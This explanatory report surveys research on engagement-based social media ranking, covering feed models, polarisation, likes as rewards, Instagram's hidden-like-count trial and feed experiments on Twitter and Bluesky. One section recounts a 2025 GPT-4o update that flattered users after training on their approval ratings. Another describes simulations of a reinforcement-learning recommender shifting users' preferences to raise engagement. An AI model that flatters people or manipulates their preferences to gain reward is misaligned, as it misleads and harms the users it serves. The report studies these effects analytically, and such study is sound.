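A platform can give each user a different feed, so it needn't compromise between users as a newspaper does when it prints one edition for all its readers. It can also slant a feed just by choosing which posts to show, even if every post is accurate. The analogy is imperfect because, in the model, newspapers know what readers believe and readers know roughly how slanted each paper is. Platforms have to infer beliefs from behaviour, and if Pariser is right that the filter bubble is invisible, users can't judge the slant of their own feeds.

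### Users who want two things at once

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers choose a newspaper that suits them. Kleinberg and colleagues turn their example of the party guest and the potato chips into a model in which people don't always choose what they want. They divide the user into an impulsive self and a considered self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The model counts only the considered self's benefit as the user's.

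Each post costs the user 1 in time and is worth v to the considered self, for as long as that self is still interested. After each post there is a probability q that it wants another. The probability that the impulsive self will keep going is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". On average:

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so the considered self wants ten posts. If the posts aren't moreish at all, the user views ten and gains 5. If p is 0.8, the user views fourteen, four of them unwanted, and gains only 1. At p = 5/6, the user views fifteen and gains nothing. If the posts become any more moreish, the considered self expects to lose by opening the app, and so stops using it.

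A platform that tracked only how long people stayed would see the number of posts viewed rise steadily to fifteen, and then see the user suddenly leave. It also couldn't tell moreish posts from good ones. If the posts had no moreishness but were good enough for the considered self to want fourteen, the user would view fourteen and gain 7 instead of 1. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit. In a second case, where posts become more valuable as they become more moreish, engagement and benefit rise together at first, but maximising engagement still leaves the user with zero benefit.

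The zero depends on users knowing how long they will stay. Users who underestimate their time on an app could keep opening it even if it makes them worse off.

The model doesn't address political agreement. It would count against agreeable posts only if they appealed more to impulse than to reflection, and it isn't clear that they do. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users didn't prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm picked for them. But they also found that ranking by what users said they wanted would reduce anger and hostility but might reinforce echo chambers, so people may, on reflection, want less anger and just as much agreement.

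### When other people's likes shape the feed

Kleinberg and colleagues consider one user at a time. Germano and colleagues, whose model was published in its final form in 2026, also include the effect that users have on one another. In their model, people look for information about a question with a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with a rough estimate of the answer, and these estimates are scattered around the truth. Before clicking on a news item, people can see which side it is on but not how extreme it is. Most are more likely to click on items from their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top.

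People may like or share an item after reading it, but only if it is close to their own view. People with extreme views like and share more often. The platform ranks items by popularity, counting each click as 1 and adding a weight for each like or share.

If the ranking gives no weight to likes and shares, people's clicks cluster around the truth, even though most people still favour their own side. As the weight rises, extreme users influence the ranking more, so the items they like move up and moderate people click on them too. In simulations, raising the weight from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6. The model's measure of polarisation, which compares what the two sides read, rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also rose, so a company that wanted engagement would choose a high weight.

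In this model, personalisation means giving more weight to the behaviour of people on the user's own side. It further increases polarisation and engagement but has no effect on misinformation, so a feed that separates the two sides and shows each one agreeable posts is not necessarily less accurate on average.

Germano and colleagues stress that a taste for like-minded news doesn't cause the harm by itself. If a feed's ranking gives likes no weight, people can enjoy agreeable articles without affecting what anyone else sees. They propose a tax on each like or share, meant to make platforms lower that weight.

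The results depend heavily on extreme users liking and sharing more than others. The Facebook data support this for politics, but there is less reason to expect the same effect in a feed full of sport or travel. The basic model also ranks posts by the likes they already have and shows everyone the same order. X scores posts by what each user will probably do, so the personalised version of the model is closer to X's feed.

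### Could a feed change what people want?

None of these models depends on people's tastes changing. Some researchers worry that recommenders could also change people's tastes, since some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system trained to maximise engagement over months can learn to change users' preferences. A person with a mild interest in many subjects is harder to predict, and much harder to keep engaged, than a person devoted to one subject that has plenty of posts about it. If some sequence of posts tends to turn the first kind of person into the second, the system will get a better score for showing it, and training will reinforce that behaviour. Ordinary engagement measures wouldn't flag a problem, because they give no credit for leaving users'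 preferences unchanged.

The incentive to change users is strongest in systems that use reinforcement learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. YouTube and Meta have both worked on such recommenders. A system that only predicts how someone will react to the next post has less incentive to change them, though it may still do so by accident.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who all started with similar preferences. The simulation made users more predictable if their preferences moved into certain regions. A system that optimised only for immediate engagement moved users some way towards one of these regions, and one that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead moved them much further. The planning system scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for the other. But when the researchers judged the same choices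 by the users' original preferences, the other system scored 1.99 and the planning system scored −0.08, so by their original standards users got nothing out of the planning system.

The researchers then retrained the planning system to also give weight to the users' original preferences and to the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the score by original preferences rose to 6.21.

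*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulated a simpler user, whose interest in an item shifts slightly each time they click on it or ignore it. The system showed five items at a time. Under every method except random selection, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that reinforced themselves most. Better predictions sped this up. Exploration usually slowed it, but could speed it up by helping the system find the most reinforcing items. Even random recommendations eventually led to extreme interests. The most promising remedy was a steady supply of new items, so that the system didn't have to keep showing the same ones.

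These simulations show that a recommender could shift people's preferences in this way, but not that real recommenders do. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the planning system would act on its incentive, and that some real settings may differ. Jiang and colleagues' simulated users go to extremes because the researchers gave them self-reinforcing interests. Users who got bored might behave differently.

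Direct evidence from live platforms is missing. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. This is hard to measure because the same change in a feed can have several causes. If someone's feed narrows from six subjects to two over a year, the system may have learned what they liked all along, it may have stopped testing the other four, or the person may have changed. A randomised experiment could show that a feed changes people's tastes. To show that the system does this because it increases engagement, researchers would also need to know how the company trained it.

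### Chatbots that learn from approval

Like engagement-based feeds, chatbots trained on users' approval learn from responses that tend to reward agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering, and withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes had probably weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Small-scale tests had suggested that users liked the new version. The rest of the mechanism differs, because a feed chooses among other people's posts, guesses a user's reactions from those of similar users and learns nothing about the posts it leaves out, whereas GPT-4o wrote the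 flattering answers itself.

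## Likes and replies as rewards for users and creators

People learn from approval. When someone posts a photo on Instagram, the app shows them how many likes it gets. Ranking affects how many people see the photo, so a platform can get the poster more likes, without faking any, by moving their posts up other people's feeds.

### Twitter's experiment with extra attention

In September 2021 Twitter ran an experiment on 4.9 million users who tweeted during a two-week period. It picked a third of them at random, about 1.6 million people, and multiplied the ranking scores of their tweets by 16 without their knowledge. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) compares these users with the rest by how long they spent on Twitter over the following two weeks.

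Boosted users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 for the others. Afterwards they spent about six minutes longer on Twitter, a 1% increase on the average of 589 minutes. Most of the extra attention went to a small number of people, and the median user received eight likes, retweets and replies in either group.

Dividing the extra minutes by the extra engagement gives 6/456, or about 0.013 minutes (less than a second) for each like, retweet or reply. But this calculation gives most weight to people who gained thousands of likes, who may hardly notice one more. Mummalaneni and colleagues preferred a machine-learning method that estimates a separate effect for each user from their past behaviour. The average effect was 0.14 minutes, or about eight seconds. The two estimates differ tenfold, so the size of the average response is quite uncertain, though small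 either way.

Among the most responsive 1% of users, each extra like, retweet or reply added an average of 2.4 minutes, compared with about seven seconds for everyone else. The most responsive users tended to have older accounts and more followers, but they opened Twitter on fewer days. Extra engagement also led people to post more and to like more of other people's tweets. The researchers call this a "virtuous cycle" because one user's reward can lead to rewards for others.

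The experiment counted an insulting reply the same as a compliment, so it measured the effect of attention more than of approval. Boosted users may also have gained followers, which could have encouraged them separately. The researchers found no sign that this distorted their results but couldn't rule it out.

They suggest that platforms could use such estimates in ranking:

score = predicted engagement × (1 + λ × author's response)

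Here λ is a number the company chooses, and the author's response is the extra minutes they would spend on the app after one more engagement. Suppose a reader has a 5% chance of engaging with a post by an author whose response is 2.36 minutes, and a 6% chance of engaging with a post by an author whose response is 0.12 minutes. If λ is 0.1, the first post scores 0.05 × (1 + 0.1 × 2.36) = 0.0618 and the second scores 0.06 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.12) = 0.0607. The reader sees the less appealing post first because engagement would add more to its author's time on the app.

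A platform can't do this for everyone. If Twitter had multiplied every user's scores by 16, the order of the tweets would have stayed the same.

### Learning when to post

Psychologists have compared people posting for likes to laboratory rats pressing a lever for food. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested the comparison on over a million posts by more than 4,000 people. It found that people posted sooner when likes were coming in faster, much as a theory of reward learning predicts.

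In simplified form, such a model assumes that people expect a certain number of likes and adjust the expectation after each post:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (likes received − old expectation)

If someone expects 10 likes and gets 30, a learning rate of 0.1 raises their expectation to 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12. The model predicts that they will post again a little sooner.

Likes only partly explain how often people post. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, fitted seven models to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The models that fitted best combined reward learning with habit, the tendency to keep posting at a recent pace however many likes the posts get. Frequent posters showed more signs of habit. This is consistent with the Twitter experiment, in which less regular users responded most. Younger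 people and women adjusted more to likes, while older people and men were more habitual.

Records of past posts can't establish on their own that likes cause people to post. A football fan may tweet more and get more likes during a cup final simply because the match is on. Lindström and colleagues therefore also ran an online experiment with 176 people and confirmed that likes affected how quickly participants posted. Field experiments have been less consistent. Mummalaneni and colleagues cite two small ones on online forums, where extra recognition from other members had no significant effect on later activity.

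### Learning to express outrage

Likes may also affect what people post. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People whose outraged tweets received more likes and retweets were more likely to express outrage later. The researchers also ran two experiments, with 240 participants in total, in which they controlled the feedback, and these had similar results.

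Users also copied the people around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, feedback had less effect on whether users expressed it. So likes may matter most for people who don't yet know what their audience wants to hear.

Most of the data from the 7,331 users is observational, and the experiments were small and short. The study also measured what people expressed, and people can learn to sound angrier without feeling angrier.

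Outrage tends to attract the rewards that would teach people to express it. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites a finding by Brady and colleagues that, in Twitter debates on contentious topics, each word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. If most of those retweets come from the poster's own side, the poster gets approval for attacking the other side.

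### Instagram's trial of hidden like counts

Instagram had found that like counts put some people off posting. Among teenagers who had started a post and abandoned it, 37% said one reason was that it wouldn't get enough likes or comments. The company had a commercial interest in keeping young people happy with the app. More than 40% of Instagram's users were 22 or younger, according to The Wall Street Journal (2021).

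In 2019 Instagram tested hiding like counts, under the name Project Daisy. For six weeks from 14 November, it hid the counts on other people's posts from 12% of its monthly users, who could still see the counts on their own. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a discussion paper by Harvard researchers, reports the results, drawing on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021.

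Instagram surveyed about 5,500 younger users after seven weeks. The table shows their average answers, where a higher number means more of what the question asked about.

| Question | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How much did you care how many likes you got? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
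| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Would hiding the counts make Instagram better for you? | 3.12 | 3.30 |

Younger users compared likes slightly less often (about 0.14 SD) but felt no better when looking at their feeds. Older users felt very slightly worse after three weeks, though this difference had mostly disappeared by the seventh.

The discussion paper nevertheless says the trial had positive effects on teenagers' wellbeing. This claim seems to rest mainly on the last row, which records what people thought of the feature, not how they felt. Facebook's employees were more cautious, writing in a 2020 slide for Mark Zuckerberg, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures," according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Screenagers, the website of a documentary about children and screens. A larger internal survey that year did find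 that hiding the counts reduced negative social comparison (feeling worse about oneself after seeing other people's posts), but only by 2%.

Instagram's revenue fell by 1.0% in the trial, give or take 0.9 percentage points. People saw about as many adverts in their feeds as before but clicked on 0.9% fewer. They also spent 0.3% less time on the app, gave 1.2% fewer likes and wrote 2.1% fewer comments. One reason may be that viewers use like counts to decide what is worth their time. A participant said they would normally scroll past a meme, but might read it if it had 100,000 likes.

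The company had also hoped that people would feel freer to post. Another participant liked the idea that "I'll be the only one that will notice if it flopped". The trial's results were too imprecise to show whether people did post more. Teenagers' feed posts rose by 14%, but the margin of error was 29 percentage points.

Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching the feature on Instagram, but called this "a judgment call". They cited enthusiasm from policymakers, journalists and academics as a reason to launch. They recommended dropping a similar test on Facebook, where few people were worried about likes. Instagram planned to launch the feature on 3 March 2020 but didn't, and a later internal document discussed blocking it because it had missed commercial targets, including one for revenue.

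*Are you 'frenvious' on Instagram?* (Abril, 2021) reported that by April 2021 Instagram was testing an option that let users choose whether to hide like counts. Instagram released the option that May, with counts visible by default, and said that hiding them had been "beneficial for some, and annoying to others".

Massachusetts disputes that explanation in a lawsuit against Meta (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2023). The state alleges that researchers recommended the feature again in October 2020, that Meta defunded their team later that year, and that Meta held back partly because of "non-trivial revenue impacts". The state chose which internal messages to quote, but the discussion paper also shows that revenue was part of the decision. The weak results for wellbeing gave Meta another reason to hesitate, and the documents don't show which reason mattered more.

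The complaint also quotes an internal finding that only 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn the feature on themselves, but 35% left the counts hidden when Meta turned it on for them. Estimating from behaviour how many people wanted hidden counts would give a figure almost fifty times higher in the second case.

In August 2026, in a settlement with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories, Meta (2026) agreed to hide like counts from teenagers by default on Instagram and Facebook. The agreement goes further than the 2019 trial because it also covers likes on teenagers' own posts. The court entered the settlement on 26 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

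### How creators adapt to ranking

Creators post regularly for an audience, often to earn money, so they have more reason than other users to pay attention to likes and views. They can use these numbers to judge what their audience enjoys, but ranking can exaggerate the differences between posts.

Suppose a vlogger whose followers love electric cars makes one video praising the cars and another about their faults. If 6% of viewers like the first and 5% like the second, the audience only slightly prefers praise. But suppose the platform predicts this and shows the first video to 10,000 people and the second to 4,000. The vlogger then gets 600 likes for praise and 200 for criticism. Praise now looks three times as popular, so the vlogger's next video will probably praise electric cars too.

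The supply of posts can change even if no creator changes what they post. If creators who challenge their audiences get fewer views, more of them will quit, and a larger share of posts will come from creators who please their audiences. A diversity rule would then have fewer good challenging posts to choose from.

The clearest examples of creators adapting are changes in format, such as misleading thumbnails on YouTube and very short videos on TikTok. There is less direct evidence that creators make their posts more agreeable. The study of outrage comes closest, but it looked at Twitter users in general rather than creators. The Twitter experiment showed that people post more when they get more engagement, but the results described here don't cover whether they changed what they said.

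Creators also post for status. Mummalaneni and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which Toubia and Stephen added fake followers to randomly chosen Twitter accounts and concluded that people post partly because they enjoy it, but more because of how it makes them look. Mummalaneni and colleagues also cite a study in which users who received a digital badge from a platform posted more but at first spent less time on other people's posts.

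Some platforms also pay creators, and the payment terms can reward different things than the ranking algorithm does. When X began sharing advertising revenue with creators in 2023, it paid them for adverts shown among the replies to their posts, so a post that started a long argument could earn more than one that people enjoyed but didn't reply to. In 2024 X switched to paying for engagement from its paying subscribers. TikTok's Creativity Program, which also began in 2023, paid only for videos longer than a minute, even though ranking tended to favour shorter ones. These terms show what the companies wanted creators to make, but measuring their effect would require comparing what creators posted with and without the money.

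## What engagement ranking puts in front of people

Researchers have tested whether feeds favour agreeable posts by comparing what people saw with what a different ranking would have shown them. On Facebook, the largest share of posts comes from people and pages on the user's own political side, but ranking seems to explain only part of that. Ranking has a clearer effect on anger, as feeds ranked by engagement on Twitter and Bluesky contained more of it than feeds in date order.

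### How much comes from the user's own side

The best figures for Facebook date from 2020, when Meta gave a group of academics unusual access to its data. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured what American adults saw in their feeds in the three months to late September, shortly before the presidential election. About 231 million people in the US used Facebook each month at the time. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta couldn't block the results.

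Facebook's software gave each user a political score from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and the researchers treated users above 0.5 as conservative and everyone else as liberal. Pages and groups got the average score of their audiences. Friends, pages and groups that scored 0.4 or below counted as liberal sources, those that scored 0.6 or above counted as conservative, and the rest counted as neither. A source was like-minded if it was on the same side as the user.

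The median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Users varied a lot, however.

| Share of feed from like-minded sources | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Over 75% | 20.6% |
| 50–75% | 30.6% |
| 25–50% | 25.6% |
| Under 25% | 23.1% |

About a fifth of the 231 million users, or more than 45 million people, were in something like an echo chamber. The share was hardly higher among people who used Facebook every day (21.1%). Only about a third of users got a quarter or more of their feed from opposing sources.

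These figures are based on who posted something, not what the post contained, so a liberal friend's puppy photo counts as like-minded content for a liberal user. Most posts were similarly non-political. Political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news 6.7%. The pattern was slightly stronger for political posts alone. The median user got 55% of them from like-minded sources, and 29% of users got more than three-quarters from such sources.

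The figures also date from 2020, when Facebook's feed consisted mostly of posts from friends, pages and groups that users had chosen. Recommended videos from strangers now make up much of the feed, and their political mix may differ from that of friends' posts.

### How divided the news is

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) covers only political news, using data on 208 million American users from the same election. It measures segregation on a scale from 0, where liberals and conservatives get exactly the same news, to 1, where they have none in common. It found that segregation was high and lopsided, with a substantial part of the news reaching an audience made up of conservatives.

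How much Democrats' and Republicans' feeds appear to differ depends heavily on whether researchers compare outlets or individual articles. A Democrat and a Republican may both read the New York Times on Facebook, but the Democrat may see columns by Paul Krugman, who is on the left, while the Republican sees columns by Bret Stephens, who is on the right. A study that gives every New York Times article the same political score will miss this difference.

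Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, measured the political slant of individual articles. They had experts rate about 3,000 articles from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing), trained a language model on the ratings, and used it to score about a million articles that some 100 US outlets published in 2019. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles in the same outlet. They then combined the scores with Facebook's data on clicks. The gap in slant between the average article Republicans read and the average article Democrats read was 89% of the gap between the New York Times and Fox News. When the researchers gave each article its outlet's average score instead, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was about a third smaller.

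Facebook may not be the main cause of that wide gap. Braghieri and colleagues also had browsing records from a sample of American adults, in which people who started on social media read only slightly more polarised news than people who went straight to an outlet's home page. The home-page readers divided themselves by choosing different outlets, while the social media readers also saw different articles from the same outlet.

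### Ranking, friends and personal choice

A feed may be one-sided because the user's friends are, because the algorithm favours agreeable posts, or because the user clicks only on what suits them. González-Bailón and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing the news that users could have seen, given their friends, pages and groups, with the news that ranking put in their feeds and the news they engaged with. Segregation rose at each step, which suggests that ranking and choice both add to it.

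Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher, disputes the part about ranking. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing (2023) points out that segregation rose after ranking when the researchers compared websites, but did not rise on average when they compared individual links. Messing thinks comparing links is the better measure, because a site such as YouTube hosts videos from both extremes.

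Suppose users' friends share links to Fox News, MSNBC and YouTube, and that liberals and conservatives see completely different YouTube videos. A comparison of websites would still count YouTube as a source both groups share. If the algorithm then shows fewer YouTube links, perhaps because Facebook's own videos load faster, segregation by website rises even though nobody's news has become more one-sided. Messing offers this only as a possible explanation.

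Messing has a stake in the argument. A 2015 study that Messing co-wrote, partly while working at Facebook, concluded that people's choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm did. But the objection uses the newer paper's own figures, and González-Bailón and colleagues warn that comparing websites understates segregation. The average also combines opposite effects, since ranking slightly increased segregation for links shared by friends and pages but reduced it for links shared in groups.

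Braghieri and colleagues found that what appeared in people's feeds accounted for 83% of the partisan gap in what they clicked on, and their choice of what to click accounted for the other 17%. They also estimated that if feeds had shown only the articles friends shared, the gap in what people saw would still have been at least 60% as large. Multiplying the two figures (0.83 × 0.6 ≈ 0.50) suggests that, roughly, friends' sharing explains at least half of the gap in clicks. After subtracting the 17% for people's own choices, ranking and the pages people chose to follow would together explain at most a third.

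Experiments that turn ranking off test its effects more directly. Messing describes one that Guess and colleagues ran on Facebook in 2020. The ranked feed contained more posts from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did, but also more from opposing sources and fewer from the middle. Among political posts, it contained fewer from like-minded sources. So Facebook's ranking did not simply sort people into political camps, at least during the 2020 election.

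People don't build their friend networks entirely on their own either. Facebook suggests friends, pages and groups, and its suggestions affect which posts are available to the feed. If those suggestions favour similar people, a study that starts from users' existing networks will count part of the algorithm's effect as the users' own choice.

Research on YouTube also suggests that users are partly responsible for the extreme videos they see. Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links on other sites, so many of them may have been looking for such videos already. Critics had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" to these videos.

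TikTok is harder to judge from this evidence. Its For You page doesn't depend on friends or subscriptions, so the algorithm would be a much larger cause of any one-sided feed there.

### Anger on Twitter

Milli and colleagues' study of 806 Twitter users is the most detailed comparison of a real ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023, the researchers recruited American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the tweets from the participants' ranked feeds while covering the page so that they couldn't read the tweets first. The researchers left out adverts.

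Participants then rated the top ten tweets from each feed, mixed together. For each tweet, they said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they thought a tweet was political, they also said where it stood between far left and far right, whether it expressed hostility towards a political group, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

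| Share of political tweets that... | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| expressed hostility to a political group | 46% | 38% |
| came from the reader's own side | 50% | 48% |
| came from the other side | 16% | 11% |

The ranked feed was angrier and more hostile than the chronological feed, but its political tweets were slightly less one-sided. Tweets from the reader's own side outnumbered those from the other side by about three to one in the ranked feed and by more than four to one in the chronological feed.

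Across all tweets, authors in the ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD), anxiety (0.23 SD) and sadness (0.22 SD). For political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD, which is large for a study of this kind. Readers' own feelings changed less. The ranked tweets made them angrier by 0.27 SD, or 0.37 SD for political tweets, but also slightly happier, by 0.12 SD. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because they thought a company would want users to enjoy themselves and come back.

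The ranked tweets also made people feel worse about the other political side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). Both changes are small, and the researchers recorded them straight after each tweet, so they may not have lasted.

People rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06 SD), but they rated the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's tests had found that ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, and *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that it increased engagement in a seven-week experiment in 2023. The algorithm was therefore better at getting people to react to political tweets than at finding ones they wanted.

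Readers might misjudge the emotions of a tweet's author, especially one they disagree with, so Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets, and got similar results. They also cite an audit of Twitter by Bouchaud and colleagues, which found more emotional tweets in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. Participants also rated about twenty tweets one by one, whereas people normally scroll past most of what they see. The algorithm may have influenced the chronological feed too, because people tend to follow accounts that ranking has shown them. If ranking had led them to follow angrier accounts, both feeds would have contained angrier tweets, and the study would have underestimated the effect of ranking.

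X has since replaced its ranking system and lowered the weight on replies, so the size of the difference in 2023 may not apply today. But Nikita Bier's 2026 comments about angry replies and ragebait fit the same pattern.

### What people would choose for themselves

Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, −1 if the user did not, and 0 if the user was indifferent. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random.

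A feed based on asking people what they wanted was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranked feed, and it made people happier. Asking people what they want therefore seems likely to make social media much more pleasant.

But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. People objected to hostility when it was aimed at their own side, and the fall in hostility came almost entirely from removing those attacks. Attacks on their opponents remained about as common as before.

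A feed that followed these preferences could easily be more flattering than Twitter's. It would be calmer and show people fewer posts that contradicted them, but it would still show them posts saying their opponents were awful. The feed's effect on how readers felt about the two sides did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's.

The preferences might look different with more tweets to choose from. Twitter's algorithm had picked half of the tweets in the pool, so the pool may have contained few polite tweets from the other side. Users who rejected sneering tweets from their political opponents might have welcomed thoughtful ones. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

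The type of group may matter too. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues that looked at racial or religious groups instead of political ones. It found that engagement-based ranking increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. People may favour their own race or religion on impulse but reject that preference on reflection, while being content to favour their own party.

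### Three feeds on Bluesky

Outside researchers can compare Twitter's feeds but can't change how Twitter ranks posts. Bluesky lets anyone build a feed, so Brady, Doyle and colleagues wrote their own algorithms for it (*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, 2026). They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and assigned each person one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

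The engagement-based feed imitated those on X and Facebook. It started with the posts with the most engagement on Bluesky over the past day and week, then selected those most similar to posts the user had engaged with before. The second feed put the newest posts first. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", also predicted engagement, but it ranked political posts lower if they were toxic or came from "superposters", people who had posted more than five times in a day, and higher if they made a constructive argument.

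Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that, compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, puts the post-election increase in political posts at 57.3%, so the 80% figure may apply only to outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political to begin with, and about 6% were toxic.

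The study's chronological feed drew on the general stream of Bluesky posts, whereas the usual comparison uses only posts from accounts the user follows. The engagement-based feed therefore differed in which posts were available as well as in their order. The 80% figure measures what happens when a feed selects popular posts from a whole network, so it isn't directly comparable with the Twitter results. This kind of selection may be closer to what platforms do now that they recommend so many posts from strangers.

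Posts from strangers were more toxic in every week of the study. At the peak, 15.8% of posts from outside users' networks were toxic, compared with 10.0% of those from inside. If the same is true elsewhere, the shift from friends' posts to recommended ones could make feeds more hostile even if platforms don't change how they weigh replies or likes.

People with the engagement-based feed came to think their own side disliked the other side more, particularly after the election. But they also underestimated how acceptable other users found toxic posts. Brady suspects this is because toxic posts attract criticism, so people who see more of them also see more users objecting. Before the election, people with the engagement-based feed thought Bluesky contained slightly less toxic and political content than people with the chronological feed did.

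The feeds didn't significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. Kellogg Insight reports that few of them engaged with toxic posts at all, which suggests that a small number of very active users produced much of the engagement that spread such posts. A person's feed can therefore fill with outrage because other people engage with it, even if that person never has.

The third feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one, and people who used it said they enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the researchers weren't making any top-down decision about content and had only reduced the influence of extreme users. But the algorithm's formula also penalised toxic political posts directly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quietening the most prolific users from the effect of hiding rude posts.

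Although its formula rewarded constructive posts, the third feed contained slightly fewer of them than the engagement-based feed. Superposters wrote more toxic posts than other people but also more posts that the software classed as constructive, so ranking superposters lower removed some of both. About 10% of constructive posts also expressed outrage, typically by adding a line of condemnation after a reasoned argument, and the engagement-based feed favoured those posts.

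Bluesky's users lean left, and the participants knew they were in a study. They had to log in twice a day and engage at least three times a week, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would gradually stop using a calmer feed. Of the 1,834 who tried their assigned feed, about 80% finished, and the completion rate didn't differ significantly between the groups.

### Does hostility keep people on the app?

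Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through adverts on Twitter, to install a browser extension whose purpose they described only vaguely. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of them for six weeks, usually before they could see it.

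The extension used software that estimates what fraction of people would call a post toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that someone might leave the discussion. It hid anything that scored above 0.3, which removed about 7% of posts and comments and cut the average toxicity score of what people saw by 73%.

People with the cleaner feeds used the platforms less. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (9%) and 0.6 fewer on YouTube (7%). Their time on Twitter didn't change significantly, but they opened it less often. They also saw 27% fewer adverts on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. The combined measure of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, which is small but notable given that only one post in fourteen was removed.

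Much of the time seems to have gone to other sites. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. Some participants may have been looking for the arguments they were missing. A company that cleaned up its feed while its competitors didn't might therefore lose users to them.

People may also have left because the extension had disrupted a feed that was tuned to them. A group with a random 7% of posts hidden would have tested this, but the researchers didn't include one. They point instead to the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, in which cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third had no significant effect on time spent on Facebook. This shows that people don't necessarily leave when their feed is changed. It also suggests that, in the short run, Facebook users missed like-minded posts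 less than the extension's users missed toxic ones, though the two experiments differed in too many ways for a firm comparison.

A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people supports the idea that toxicity itself attracts attention. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, even though this took time and earned them nothing. The researchers also asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts in a later task. There was some evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than a neutral one, which suggests they disliked it. Swearing made no difference, and people found the profane post more entertaining than a cleaner version.

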